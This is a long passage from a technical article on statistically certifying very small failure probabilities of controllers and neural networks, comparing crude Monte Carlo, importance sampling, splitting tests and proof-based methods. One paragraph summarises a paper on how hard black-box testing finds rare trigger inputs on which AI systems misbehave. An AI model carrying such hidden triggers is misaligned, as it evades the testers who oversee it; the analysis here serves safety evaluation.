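The empirical Bernstein bound can't go below its range term of 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is almost three times the bound from a million crude Monte Carlo runs with no failures. The two methods perform equally well at a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, where a million crude runs would find about forty failures. Gaffke's bound is tighter, but at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ it only matches crude sampling.

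One of the paper's four authors works at DNV, a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial systems. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* presents the method to practitioners and suggests that it can greatly improve on crude testing when failures are very rare. That is true of the estimate. With a perfect failure-seeking distribution, it would be accurate to a fraction of a percent in every row with a positive μ. But the certified bound must also allow for failures the search missed, and this allowance stays the same as μ falls.

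A tester who has no information about where failures can occur cannot shrink the allowance much by choosing test points more evenly, learning from each result or making better use of the weights.

### Failures scattered at random

The proof compares two controllers that a tester usually cannot tell apart. The first can be any controller, with failure set F₀ and failure probability μ₀, which may be zero. To construct the second, we divide the inputs into M cells, each with probability 1/M under p, and spoil each cell independently with probability s. Such a division exists for any M if p is continuous. The second controller fails everywhere in a spoiled cell and behaves like the first elsewhere. As M grows, its failure probability converges to μ₀ + s(1 − μ₀) by the law of large numbers.

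The tester runs the same procedure on both controllers, with the same random numbers and at most n runs. The procedure can be anything, including crude sampling, importance sampling with any weights, a proposal that changes after every run, or a fixed grid. Until a run lands in a spoiled cell, both controllers give the same results, so the tester picks the same next input for both. Each new cell is spoiled with probability s, regardless of where it lies or why the tester chose it. Revisiting a cell adds no chance of finding a spoiled one. The two experiments are therefore identical with probability at least (1 − s)^n.

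The weights can't help, because they are the same for both controllers. Having the simulator score how close each run came to failing doesn't help either, since scores outside the spoiled cells are unchanged.

Let U be a certified upper bound that is valid for every failure set, and consider the chance that it comes out below μ₀ + u(1 − μ₀) on the first controller. Call this chance γ, and choose s slightly above u. Whether a cell is spoiled has no effect on the first experiment, so the second controller gets the same low bound with probability at least γ(1 − s)^n. But the second controller's failure probability is almost certainly above μ₀ + u(1 − μ₀), so each such result is an error. A valid bound makes errors with probability at most δ. Letting M grow and s approach u gives γ(1 − u)^n ≤ δ, or

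P( U < μ₀ + u(1 − μ₀) ) ≤ δ/(1 − u)^n.

Setting u = 1 − δ^(1/(2n)), which is about ln(1/δ)/(2n), makes the right-hand side equal √δ. A valid bound therefore comes within about ln(1/δ)/(2n) of the true failure probability in at most a fraction √δ of experiments. For a controller that never fails, all n runs are clean, so this limits how low the bound can go after n clean runs.

With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 runs, the bound for a failure-free controller can be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at most 22% of the time. Crude sampling always gives 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ on such a controller. The 22% can't be improved in general, because a tester could reach it with a valid but undesirable procedure that, after a sample with no failures, reports 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ with probability 22% and otherwise reports 1.

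Averaging the bound over experiments removes the appeal of such lotteries. Integrating the inequality above over u shows that the average of U is at least about

μ₀ + (ln(1/δ) − 1 + δ)/n.

For a controller without failures, this is 2.05/n at 95% confidence, compared with 3.0/n for crude sampling. At δ = 10⁻⁶ it is 12.8/n, compared with 13.8/n for crude sampling. So no valid method can lower crude sampling's average bound by more than about a third at 95% confidence, or 7% at δ = 10⁻⁶.

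### What importance sampling can still gain

The same inequality gives the number of runs needed to meet a target. If a failure-free controller is to get a bound below τ with probability γ, the tester needs at least about

n ≥ ln(γ/δ)/τ

runs. For a 90% chance of passing at 95% confidence, this is 2.89/τ. Crude sampling needs 3.00/τ and then always passes such a controller. For the civil aviation figure of 10⁻⁹, the most ingenious adaptive method would still need 2.9 billion runs instead of three billion. A tester who can stop early faces the same limit on the average number of runs in experiments that pass.

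Importance sampling helps much more with failures that the tester has already found. A crude bound on a controller that often fails must allow for random variation in the number of failures. For the quadrotor, this adds about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, whereas half the logarithmic allowance, ln(1/δ)/(2n), is only 6.9 × 10⁻⁶. Concentrating runs on the known failures can remove most of this difference. When μ is 10⁻⁶, however, even half the allowance is about seven times μ, and an exact estimate of the known failures would hardly lower the bound.

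In the table's row for μ = 10⁻⁵, no valid method could give an upper bound that averages less than 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, and Gaffke's bound with the mixture is already 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. A better search or inequality could lower it only slightly. In the one-region gust example with 10,000 runs, a tester who has proved nothing about the controller can't get an average bound below 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, which is more than seven times μ.

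### Related published results

The closest published result is about finding a failure. In a survey of sampling algorithms, Goldreich, in *A Sample of Samplers*, considers an unknown function on a finite set that equals 1 on at least a fraction ε of the inputs, and asks how many inputs an algorithm must check to find a 1 with probability 1 − δ. Independent random checks need ln(1/δ)/ε. He proves that every algorithm needs at least

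ln(1/(2δ))/(2ε)

checks when ε is at most 1/8, unless that is close to the number of inputs. At δ = 0.05 this is 1.15/ε, compared with 3.0/ε for random checks. The proof also gives each input its value independently at random, with probability 1.5ε of a 1, so that the actual fraction is almost certainly at least ε.

The exception matters for small simulators. With only a million possible scenarios, as in an earlier example, the tester could run them all and know μ exactly. The scattered-failure argument applies only when there are many more cells than runs, as there are for any realistic controller with continuous disturbances.

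Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, consider the harder task of estimating an average to within ε in either direction. They show that about ln(1/δ)/(4ε²) samples are necessary, up to a constant inside the logarithm, even if the algorithm uses earlier results to choose each sample point. Their proof picks the function at random from all those with a given average. The values at t distinct points then have the same joint distribution whichever points are chosen, so the choice of points doesn't help. The functions in the proof have averages close to a half, so the result doesn't directly cover rare failures.

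*Strong Testability of Full Quartet Consistency with Polynomial Query Bounds* (2026) also compares two nearly identical systems. It studies how many groups of four species an algorithm must examine to tell whether all the groups fit a single evolutionary tree. It alters each group independently with probability p and shows that q adaptive queries give identical results with probability at least (1 − p)^q, which is the same step as in the proof above.

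*Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) proves a limit for certifying the reliability of a system with random answers, also with adaptive queries. Its proof must assume that no single query provides more than a fixed amount of information. This assumption is unnecessary when failures are scattered, because each new cell is then a coin flip with bias s.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) studies AI systems that misbehave only on rare trigger inputs. For independent draws, its result matches the rule of three. For adaptive testing, the paper proves only that m queries find a trigger with probability at most mε, where ε is the trigger probability. That bound alone would allow an adaptive tester to reach a 95% chance of finding a trigger with about 0.95/ε queries instead of 3/ε. The coin-flip argument rules out this reduction when triggers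 are scattered, but other arrangements can allow it.

None of these works gives a limit on certified upper bounds from weighted samples, so that limit depends on the full proof above.

### Real failures are not scattered

An engineer could fairly object that controllers don't fail at isolated points. If a gust of 4.2 standard units brings down an aircraft, a gust of 4.3 usually does too. Igel and Toussaint make the corresponding point about search algorithms in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. All algorithms that never repeat a point perform equally well on average if and only if every rearrangement of a function's values over the inputs is equally likely. Under that condition, any such algorithm needs 999 runs on average to find one of 1,000 failures among a million scenarios. They also show that the condition fails when there is a limit on how steeply the function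 can change between neighbouring inputs, as there is in most practical problems.

So the objection is correct, and a tester may rely on it, but the resulting bound holds only if failures are clustered. DNV's article calls the certified result conditional and lists its assumptions, such as a realistic simulator. The tester has to add clustering to that list and give evidence for it. A sample with no failures is not evidence of clustering, because scattered failures would very likely have produced the same result.

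Clustering by itself also helps less than one might expect. Suppose the tester knows that all failures in the gust example form one unbroken interval with probability ε, but doesn't know where it is. Place the interval at random, with every percentile of gust strength equally likely. Each run lands in the interval with probability ε, so n runs miss it with probability at least 1 − nε. By the same comparison of two controllers, a procedure that passes failure-free controllers with probability γ needs

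n ≥ (γ − δ)/ε.

Runs at evenly spaced percentiles come close to this limit, since an interval with probability above 1/n must contain one of them. The tester gets a bound of about 1/n with no chance of error, instead of 3/n at 95% confidence, but bounding a failure probability by 10⁻⁹ would still take about a billion runs. Even at δ = 10⁻⁶, knowing the shape reduces the number of runs only by a factor of around fifteen. With many inputs, a long, thin failure region can also pass between the points of an evenly spaced grid.

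Software engineers have studied the same question, because program failures often cluster in contiguous regions of the input space. *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) calculates the greatest improvement in testing that assumptions about the shape, size and orientation of these regions could bring. Some existing methods came close to that maximum without these assumptions.

Knowing where failures can't occur helps far more than knowing the shape of the failure region. In the gust example, if all failures are proven to lie at X ≥ 3, the second controller in the scattering argument can't have spoiled cells anywhere else. This is why sampling only from that region, as described earlier, could make the allowance for unseen failures about 740 times smaller.

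### A splitting test for neural networks

Some published tests seem to avoid these limits. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) studies the probability that random noise in an input changes a classifier's answer. Its test either certifies that this probability is below a critical value p_c or gives no certificate, and p_c is set as low as 10⁻⁵⁰. Even for p_c = 10⁻³⁰, crude sampling would need 4.6 × 10³⁰ runs without a failure to certify the bound at 99% confidence.

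The test is a form of importance splitting, the population method that appeared earlier as adaptive multilevel splitting. Its score h(x) is the classifier's output for the highest-scoring wrong answer minus its output for the correct one, so h(x) is positive when the classifier fails.

1. Draw N inputs from p and calculate their scores.
2. Find the input with the lowest score, and call that score L.
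3. If L is positive, every input in the population is a failure, so stop and refuse to certify.
4. Otherwise replace that input with a new draw from p, conditional on h(x) > L.
5. Return to step 2. If the lowest score is still not positive at the m-th check, certify the classifier.

With exact conditional draws, each round reduces the probability of the remaining inputs by a random factor of about e^(−1/N). More precisely, after k rounds the logarithm of the remaining probability is −(E₁ + … + E_k)/N, where the E's are independent exponential variables with mean 1. If the failure probability is p_F, the chance of certifying the classifier is therefore

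P( E₁ + … + E_m < N ln(1/p_F) ).

Tit and colleagues choose m so that this chance equals δ at p_F = p_c. It decreases as p_F rises, so the chance of a wrong certificate is at most δ for every failure probability above p_c. With N = 2, p_c = 10⁻³⁰ and δ = 0.01, m is 167. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/p_c.

This guarantee holds for any population size N, so the paper calls it non-asymptotic in the sample size. But it requires exact, independent draws in step 4. If the classifier fails only in a few tiny cells, then near the end of the procedure an exact draw has to come from those cells, and producing one requires already being able to find the failures. Exact sampling is easy in the paper's idealized example, with normal noise and a linear score, but it isn't possible with a real network.

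For real networks, Tit and colleagues copy one of the surviving inputs and move it t times. Each move adds a random disturbance, and they reject it if the resulting score isn't above L. They prove that the result approaches the exact formula exponentially fast as t grows, under a condition on the proposed moves. This guarantee is asymptotic in t, and they don't say how large t must be for a network whose failures are unknown. Their experiments used t = 20 or 40.

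With m = 167 and t = 40, the test makes about 6,700 calls to the network. In the scattering argument, we start with a network that never fails, which the test always certifies, and spoil cells with a total probability of 10⁻⁵. With probability at least 93%, all the calls miss the spoiled cells, and the test certifies a failure probability below 10⁻³⁰ for a network that fails on one in 100,000 inputs. The test is meant to issue such a wrong certificate at most 1% of the time. To limit wrong certificates to 1% when scattered failures have total probability just above p_c, the test would need about 4.6/p_c calls, as many as crude sampling.

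This test may work much better on real networks, since their scores often rise gradually towards a failure. Tit and colleagues compared it with ERAN, a program that can prove properties of networks, on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. With p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰, the test certified all 107 cases that ERAN proved safe, but also 9 of the 112 cases in which ERAN found the property to be false.

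Tit and colleagues attribute these nine errors to p_c being too high, and report that ten repetitions gave the same decisions. That explanation requires failure regions with probability below about 10⁻⁵⁰. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so if the inputs are uniform over a box, a cube of that probability would have sides 10⁻¹⁰ times as long as the box's. It seems more likely that 40 moves were too few to reach the failure regions, although some regions could be extremely thin slivers. Repetition doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the method would miss a hard-to-reach region every time.

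On images of handwritten digits at the highest noise level, the test certified 85% of cases and DeepPoly certified 22%. DeepPoly proves that the cases it certifies are robust, but it can miss some that are robust. The true share of robust cases could lie anywhere between 22% and 85%.

The later *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) also uses the gradient of the network's score, which describes how the score changes near the current input. The gradient can speed up the search when the score slopes towards a failure. But spoiling a distant cell leaves the gradient at the current input unchanged, so the scattering argument applies to gradient-based tests too.

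## Using proven limits on where failures can occur

If a tester can prove that part of the input space is safe, the limit from the previous section no longer applies there, because that part can't contain scattered failures. The rest of the input space, R, is an outer approximation of the failure set, meaning that it contains every failure and usually many safe inputs too. The tester needs fewer runs when R has a smaller probability p(R) under p, but the resulting bound depends on the proof being correct.

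### Sampling only where failures are possible

As in the earlier example with X ≥ 3, the tester simulates only the inputs from p that land in R. With K failures in n runs, the exact bound is

μ ≤ p(R) · CP(K, n, δ).

With no failures this is about p(R) ln(1/δ)/n, so certifying a failure probability of ε takes about

n = p(R) ln(1/δ)/ε

clean runs. Crude Monte Carlo needs 1/p(R) times as many. The procedure amounts to crude Monte Carlo without the simulations whose outcome the tester already knows from the proof. With p(R) = 0.0027, for example, the tester draws 3.7 million inputs from p to obtain 10,000 in R, and simulates only those 10,000.

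The table applies this to the two-region gust example, where μ is 2.64 × 10⁻⁴. It assumes 10,000 simulated runs, 95% confidence and a typical number of failures. The last column gives the bound for a different controller that never fails.

| Proven safe | p(R) | Failures | Upper bound | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| \|X\| < 2 | 0.046 | 58 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
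| \|X\| < 3 | 0.0027 | 979 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| \|X\| < 3.4 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,922 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

For the failing controller, a proof up to 2 gives most of the possible improvement, because no valid procedure can usually produce a bound below μ. For the controller that never fails, the bound keeps falling in proportion to p(R).

Certifying a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ with 10,000 failure-free runs requires p(R) to be at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. In the gust example, this means proving the controller safe for every |X| below 4.65. With a million runs, proving it safe for every |X| below 3.59 would be enough. A better proposal distribution inside R can't reduce these requirements much, because the scattered-failure argument still applies there. The average bound for a failure-free controller is therefore at least about 2.05 p(R)/n at 95% confidence.

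A controller that runs for many steps needs a much stronger proof. Suppose it faces 200 independent standard normal disturbances, and the engineer proves it safe when all of them stay below 3 in size. About 42% of runs contain at least one larger disturbance, so p(R) is 0.42 and the proof saves little more than half the runs. Lowering p(R) to 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ requires a proof that covers disturbances up to 5.64 in size. This proof has to cover 200 consecutive disturbances of 5.64 standard deviations in the same direction, a sequence that is extremely unlikely under p and might make even a good controller fail.

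A limit on the whole sequence fits p better. Sequences whose squared disturbances add up to less than 303 also account for all but 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ of the nominal probability. The largest constant gust among them is only 1.23 standard deviations, so the proof is much more likely to succeed, provided the verification tool can use such a limit.

### When R misses some failures

If failures outside R have total probability η, the bound becomes

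μ ≤ p(R) · CP(K, n, δ) + η.

The leak η adds directly to the bound, and more runs inside R don't reduce η. A leak of 10⁻⁷ hardly affects a bound of 10⁻⁴, but it makes a claimed bound of 10⁻⁹ too low by a factor of a hundred.

The sample contains no inputs from outside R, so it can't show whether failures occur there. If a tester wrongly believes that all failures in the two-region example lie at X ≥ 3, another 10,000 runs outside R would have a 90% chance of exposing the mistake. But if m runs outside R produce no failures, they only show that η is below about 3/m, so checking a claimed η of 10⁻⁹ this way takes as many runs as crude sampling. Such runs are a good way to catch serious mistakes in R, but a small η has to be established by the proof.

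The tester should also check every run the project has already made for failures outside R. A single one proves that R is wrong, even if it came from a search that can't contribute to the bound.

### Proving boxes of inputs safe

The most reliable way to obtain R is to have a program prove parts of the input space safe. Hansen, Wrage and colleagues did this for small C programs in *Semantic Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking* (2015). They used an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that there are none. Their method works as follows:

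1. Translate the program into conditions that hold exactly when an input makes it fail.
2. Ask the solver whether any input in a given box satisfies them.
3. If the solver proves that none does, discard the box.
4. Otherwise cut the box into two halves of equal probability and repeat, down to a fixed depth.

The boxes left at the end form R. If the solver runs out of time on a box, the method keeps that box, which can make R larger than necessary, but R still contains every failure. At depth k every box has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so p(R) is the number of remaining boxes divided by 2ᵏ, and the tester doesn't have to estimate it.

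On the simplest of four problems, 9 of 4,096 boxes remained at depth 12, so p(R) was 0.0022. Estimating the failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁴ to within 1% took 26,400 runs instead of 16.8 million. On a problem with six random inputs, in which two senders compete for a channel, 18% of the probability remained at depth 10. Going to depth 12 removed no more, and the number of runs fell by a factor of only 5.5.

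Hansen and colleagues report relative errors, but their runs would also support certified bounds. In their fourth problem, a bouncing ball falls into a small hole with probability 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, and p(R) is 0.012. Ten thousand runs inside R would produce about 24 hits and a 95% upper bound of 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. A crude sample of the same size would usually contain no hits, which would give an upper bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. The solver would need a depth of at least 19 to certify a bound of 10⁻⁹ from 10,000 runs without a hit, even if it discarded every box but one.

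Finding the proof can take longer than the sampling it saves. For an air hockey problem, the solver took nearly four minutes, while crude sampling reached 1% accuracy in seven seconds. The proof is more worthwhile when each simulation is slow, as vehicle simulations often are.

The guarantee also depends on how the program is translated for the solver. The solver uses exact real numbers, while the compiled program rounds its arithmetic, and the user has to state how many times each loop can repeat. A rounding difference or a wrong loop limit could make the solver discard a box that contains failures. The estimates agreed with crude sampling to within about 0.3% on all four problems, so any failure probability missed in discarded boxes was a small share of μ. That comparison took up to 33 billion crude runs, which was possible only because the programs ran very fast.

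### Neural networks and closed loops

Similar methods exist for neural networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe when its input is random. The method divides the input space with regression trees and looks for regions where the output is provably safe or unsafe. Sampling helps find the boundary between these regions, but the guarantee comes from the proofs. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for sampling-based verification of networks, mentions branch-and-bound methods that also bound the safety probability from both sides.

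A tester could sample whatever such a method leaves undecided. If A is the part proven to fail and D the undecided part, then

μ ≤ p(A) + p(D) · CP(K, n, δ),

where K counts the failures among n runs drawn from D. In the gust example, suppose the verifier proves |X| < 3 safe and also proves that the controller fails at X ≥ 4.2 and X ≤ −3.7. The bound from 10,000 runs falls only from 2.78 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.74 × 10⁻⁴. Proofs of failure reduce the sampling error for failures that are already common in R, so for a very reliable controller only the proofs of safety matter.

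Verifying a controller is harder than verifying one pass through its network, because the simulation calls the network at every step and each output changes the next input. Reachability analysis handles this by computing, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If the set never includes an unsafe state, all the starting inputs are safe. The computed set has to be larger than the true set of reachable states at each step, and the excess tends to accumulate. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) notes that classical methods often scale poorly, handle neural components badly and give conservative bounds. It speeds up the computation by running it in parallel and trains networks to be easier to certify. An overly conservative analysis makes R larger, so the tester needs more runs, but the bound remains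 valid.

Some safe sets come from sampling instead of proof. *From Global to Local* (2026) certifies a set of starting states from which a learned controller should reach its goal safely. With high confidence, at most a fraction ε of sampled states are wrongly included. If R is the complement of this set, the leak is at most ε under the paper's sampling distributions, but it could be larger under p, the distribution of states the system meets at runtime. If p is at most c times the sampling density, the leak is at most cε.

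A certificate of this kind can't produce a bound far below that of crude sampling, because showing that the leak is small takes as many runs as crude sampling would. The tester also has to include the certificate's chance of error in δ. The failure region that Dietrich and colleagues learned from data helps in choosing a proposal, but its leak has no proven bound, so they rightly kept drawing from all of p.

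### Monotone failures

A structural assumption can replace the solver. If increasing a disturbance never turns a failure into a safe run, a single safe run at X = 3.9 proves that every weaker gust is safe, so μ is at most P(X ≥ 3.9), or 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. This bound has no sampling error, so it needs no δ. But it can be too low if the assumption is false. The controller with two failure regions would also pass the run at 3.9, yet its μ is more than five times the bound.

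Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, assumes that the failure set is orthogonally monotone, meaning that if an input x in the positive quadrant fails, every input at least as large as x in all coordinates also fails. Each safe run then proves that the box between the origin and its input is safe. The union of these boxes, which they call the orthogonally monotone hull, contains no failures, so the region outside it is a valid R.

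Boxes cover a smooth safe region poorly when there are many inputs. Suppose the system is safe when the sum of its d non-negative inputs is below some limit. The largest box that fits covers a fraction d!/dᵈ of the safe volume, which is half for two inputs and three millionths for 15. The hull's jagged boundary also has many dominating points, and a proposal with one component per point becomes inefficient.

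Deep-PrAE smooths the boundary with a neural network, without losing validity:

1. Use any search method to collect safe and failing runs, and build the hull from the safe ones.
2. Train a network ĝ on the same runs to score how likely an input is to fail.
3. Take R to be the inputs with ĝ(x) ≥ κ, and set κ as high as possible while every input below it still lies inside the hull.
4. Find the most likely point in R, remove the half-space beyond it, and repeat until nothing in R remains.
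5. Build a mixture with one component for each point found, and draw from it to estimate p(R).

The third step protects the method against a badly trained network. An inaccurate ĝ makes R too large, but R still contains everything outside the hull. To check a value of κ, the method searches for an input outside the hull that the network classifies as safe. For networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, this search is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The search for dominating points is also a mixed-integer program when the nominal distribution is normal.

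### A numerical bound from dominating points

Arief and colleagues prove a "relaxed efficiency certificate" for this estimator. It guarantees that the estimate falls below (1 − ε)μ with probability at most δ, using a number of draws that grows only polynomially in ln(1/μ) as failures become rarer. A tester can't determine from this growth rate whether 20,000 draws are enough for a particular car, and the certificate allows the estimate to be somewhat below μ.

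The construction still provides a ceiling on the weights, which is enough for a certified bound. Let λ(s) be the logarithm of the average of exp(s·X) under p. For a dominating point a with share αₐ, the component has density p(x) exp(sₐ·x − λ(sₐ)). The vector sₐ satisfies I(a) = sₐ·a − λ(sₐ), where I measures how improbable a point is. For standard normal inputs, sₐ is a itself, I(a) is half the squared distance of a from the origin, and the component is a normal distribution centred on a.

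Once the search for dominating points has finished, every x in R lies in the half-space of some dominating point a, which means that sₐ·(x − a) ≥ 0. Keeping only that component in the denominator of the weight gives

w(x) ≤ exp(λ(sₐ) − sₐ·x)/αₐ

≤ exp(λ(sₐ) − sₐ·a)/αₐ = exp(−I(a))/αₐ.

The ceiling W is the largest of these values over all the dominating points. W is e⁻⁸ for the single point 4, as before, and 0.0044 for the points 4 and −3.5 with equal shares. Making each share proportional to exp(−I(a)) lowers W to the sum of those exponentials, which is 0.0025 here.

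The tester can use W in two ways. The first, used by Deep-PrAE, is to count the draws that land in R. This needs no simulation, so the tester can take millions of draws and bound p(R) very accurately. The second is to simulate the draws and count only real failures. Arief and colleagues tried this variant and warned that it lacks their certificate and could underestimate μ. But if the failures are monotone, they all lie in R and none has a weight above W, so applying Gaffke's method to fresh runs from the frozen mixture gives a certified bound.

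The allowance for unseen failures is small when the dominating points are far from the origin. In the five-dimensional ball problem described earlier, one version of Deep-PrAE had 49 mixture components with equal shares. If the closest dominating point were 4.5 from the origin, W would be 7.9 × 10⁻⁸. With 10,000 runs, the allowance would be 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹, about 0.2% of μ.

The ceiling may not hold if the search for dominating points stops early, because weights may be larger in the part of R left uncovered. The ceiling also doesn't cover inputs outside the range the integer program sets for each coordinate, so the tester has to add the probability of those inputs to the bound.

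### How tight the monotone bounds were

Arief and colleagues tested the method on a random walk with ten normal steps that fails if it rises above 11. Every upper bound was valid, and the loosest was 2.5 times μ. The tightest came from 17,500 simulated runs followed by 12,500 draws from the mixture. Crude sampling had a relative error of 15% after a million runs, which suggests that μ is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. With 17,500 crude runs, the most likely outcomes are no failures or one, which give 95% Clopper–Pearson bounds of about four and six times μ. The gain here was therefore modest, but it should be larger for rarer failures, because the hull's quality depends on safe runs near the boundary, not on how rare the failures are.

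The number of inputs matters more. Their theoretical limit on how far R extends beyond the failure set includes a term that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of simulated runs and d is the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, halving that term takes about 33,000 times as many runs.

For the car-following problem, which has 15 inputs, the upper bounds were above all the other estimates and the lower bounds were below them. At one setting, the smoothed set had 42 dominating points, while the raw hull had 5,644. Arief and colleagues say that checking a crash rate below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for crude sampling. That figure is for a sampling error of about 1%, which doesn't measure how far p(R) is above μ. The true crash probability is unknown, so nobody can check whether the upper bounds were above it.

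The evidence for monotonicity in this problem is a set of plots. Arief and colleagues varied two of the first five inputs at a time, held the others constant, and saw crashes on one side of each plot. The plots cover at most 10 of the 105 pairs of inputs and no combination of three or more. In their discussion, they describe the problem only as close to monotone. There could be exceptions. For example, a lead car that brakes early slows both cars down, which could make later braking less dangerous.

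A failing run that is smaller in every coordinate than some safe run would disprove monotonicity, and the tester can search the existing data for one without running new simulations. With 15 inputs, however, few pairs of runs are comparable. Two independent draws from the same continuous distribution, with independent coordinates, have only a 1 in 16,384 chance of being ordered in all 15 coordinates. The tester can do better by picking a safe run, reducing some of its disturbances, and simulating the result. Even if many such tests find no violation, they may have missed a small leak, which would add to the bound in full.

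### A surrogate with an allowance for leaks

Auffray and colleagues don't claim that their R contains every failure. They fit a Gaussian process to the simulator's output, a safety margin f(x) that signals failure when it falls below a threshold ρ. The fitted process predicts a mean m(x) and a standard deviation s(x) at each untested input. R consists of the inputs with

m(x) < ρ + κ s(x),

so an input is outside R only if its predicted margin is at least κ standard deviations on the safe side.

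The process also gives a probability of failure for each input outside R. Averaging those probabilities over p gives the expected leak c. By Markov's inequality, the actual leak exceeds c/δ₂ with probability at most δ₂. Using δ₁ for the binomial bound inside R, they get

μ ≤ p(R) · CP(K, n, δ₁) + c/δ₂

with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. The second term can be large. With κ = 3, the process can give an input just outside R a failure probability of 0.00135. If every excluded input were that close, c/δ₂ would be 0.13 for δ₂ = 0.01. The bound is useful only when most excluded inputs are predicted to be much safer.

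In their toy problem, μ is 4.72 × 10⁻⁴. They used 50 of the 100 runs to fit the surrogate and 50 to sample inside R. They tried three ways of choosing the fitting points, and over 100 repetitions of each, the 98% upper bound averaged 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.7 × 10⁻³. The crude bound from 100 runs without a failure is 0.038. None of the 300 bounds was below μ. When they used all 100 runs to fit the surrogate and computed bounds from it alone, some of the bounds were below μ and one was as high as 0.30.

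The surrogate suited the simulator in this case. When Auffray and colleagues left out each fitting point in turn and predicted it from the others, every standardized error was between −2 and 2. The stated 98% depends on such a fit because part of it is a probability over functions drawn from the Gaussian process. Only the binomial part holds for every possible simulator.

### The aircraft case

Auffray and colleagues applied the method to a real case in which a load released from an aircraft must not hit the aircraft as it falls. The simulation had 26 random inputs, and they allowed 2,000 runs for each flight condition. They also made 10,000 benchmark runs at each of three conditions, which let them check the surrogate. About 5% of the benchmark values fell more than three predicted standard deviations from the prediction, compared with the 0.27% expected under the model.

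For the second condition, they adjusted κ so that p(R) was 0.001, ran 1,000 simulations inside R, and reported an upper bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ at confidence 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. They set δ₁ = δ₂, so each was 6 × 10⁻⁶. With no failures, the binomial part alone is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and one failure would have raised it well above the reported value. This leaves almost nothing for c/δ₂, so c must have been below about 4 × 10⁻¹². The surrogate therefore had to be right about failures rarer than one in a hundred billion, even though its ordinary predictions were wrong nearly twenty times as often as they should have been.

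A modest error in the predicted standard deviation would overturn this. If the prediction errors are normal, having 5% of them outside the band means the true standard deviation is about 1.5 times the predicted one. An input predicted to be 7 standard deviations from failure is then only 4.6 true standard deviations away, and its failure probability rises from 1.3 × 10⁻¹² to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. If the average leak were that large, c/δ₂ would be 0.4. So the data give little support for the stated confidence of 99.9988%.

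None of the 10,000 benchmark runs collided, which by itself gives only a 90% upper bound of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, about twenty times the reported bound. The 1,000 runs inside R show only that collisions inside R have a probability below 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence.

The surrogate fitted worst at the first condition, with large errors among the runs that came closest to a collision. The predicted failure probability there was numerically zero, so the procedure classified the condition as totally safe without any runs inside R. Engineers already knew that the condition was safe, so the classification was correct, but the surrogate was weak evidence for it. Auffray and colleagues suggest increasing the process variance by hand when cross-validation looks bad. That would widen R, but a check on 1,000 points can only detect errors that affect roughly one input in a thousand or more, and c depends on far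 rarer errors.

### A simpler model that fails more often

The last approach doesn't need a set R. Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny (2012), in *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, compare the system with a simpler model that is provably at least as likely to fail. They work with Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and estimate the probability of reaching a failure state before a safe end state.

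Let v(s) be the simpler model's failure probability when it starts from the state that corresponds to s. A computer can calculate v exactly, up to rounding, because the simpler model has far fewer states. The key condition is that one step of the real system never increases v on average:

Σ P(s, s′) v(s′) ≤ v(s) for every state s,

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all next states. The proposal then moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, s′) v(s′)/v(s). These probabilities add up to at most 1, and the proposal uses whatever is left to end the run safely.

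Each step multiplies the weight by v(s)/v(s′). Along a failing run from s₀, the intermediate values cancel, and since v is 1 at failure,

w = v(s₀)/v(s₁) · v(s₁)/v(s₂) · … = v(s₀).

All failing runs therefore have the same weight, and the bound is v(s₀) · CP(K, n, δ), where v(s₀) replaces p(R). Barbot and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first importance-sampling method to give a true confidence interval rather than an approximate one.

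The proof of the condition uses coupling, which runs two copies of a chain with linked random choices so that one fails whenever the other does. In the main example, customers pass through two queues, and failure means that too many are in the system at once. The simpler model limits the second queue to a few customers and holds the rest in the first, which makes overflow more likely.

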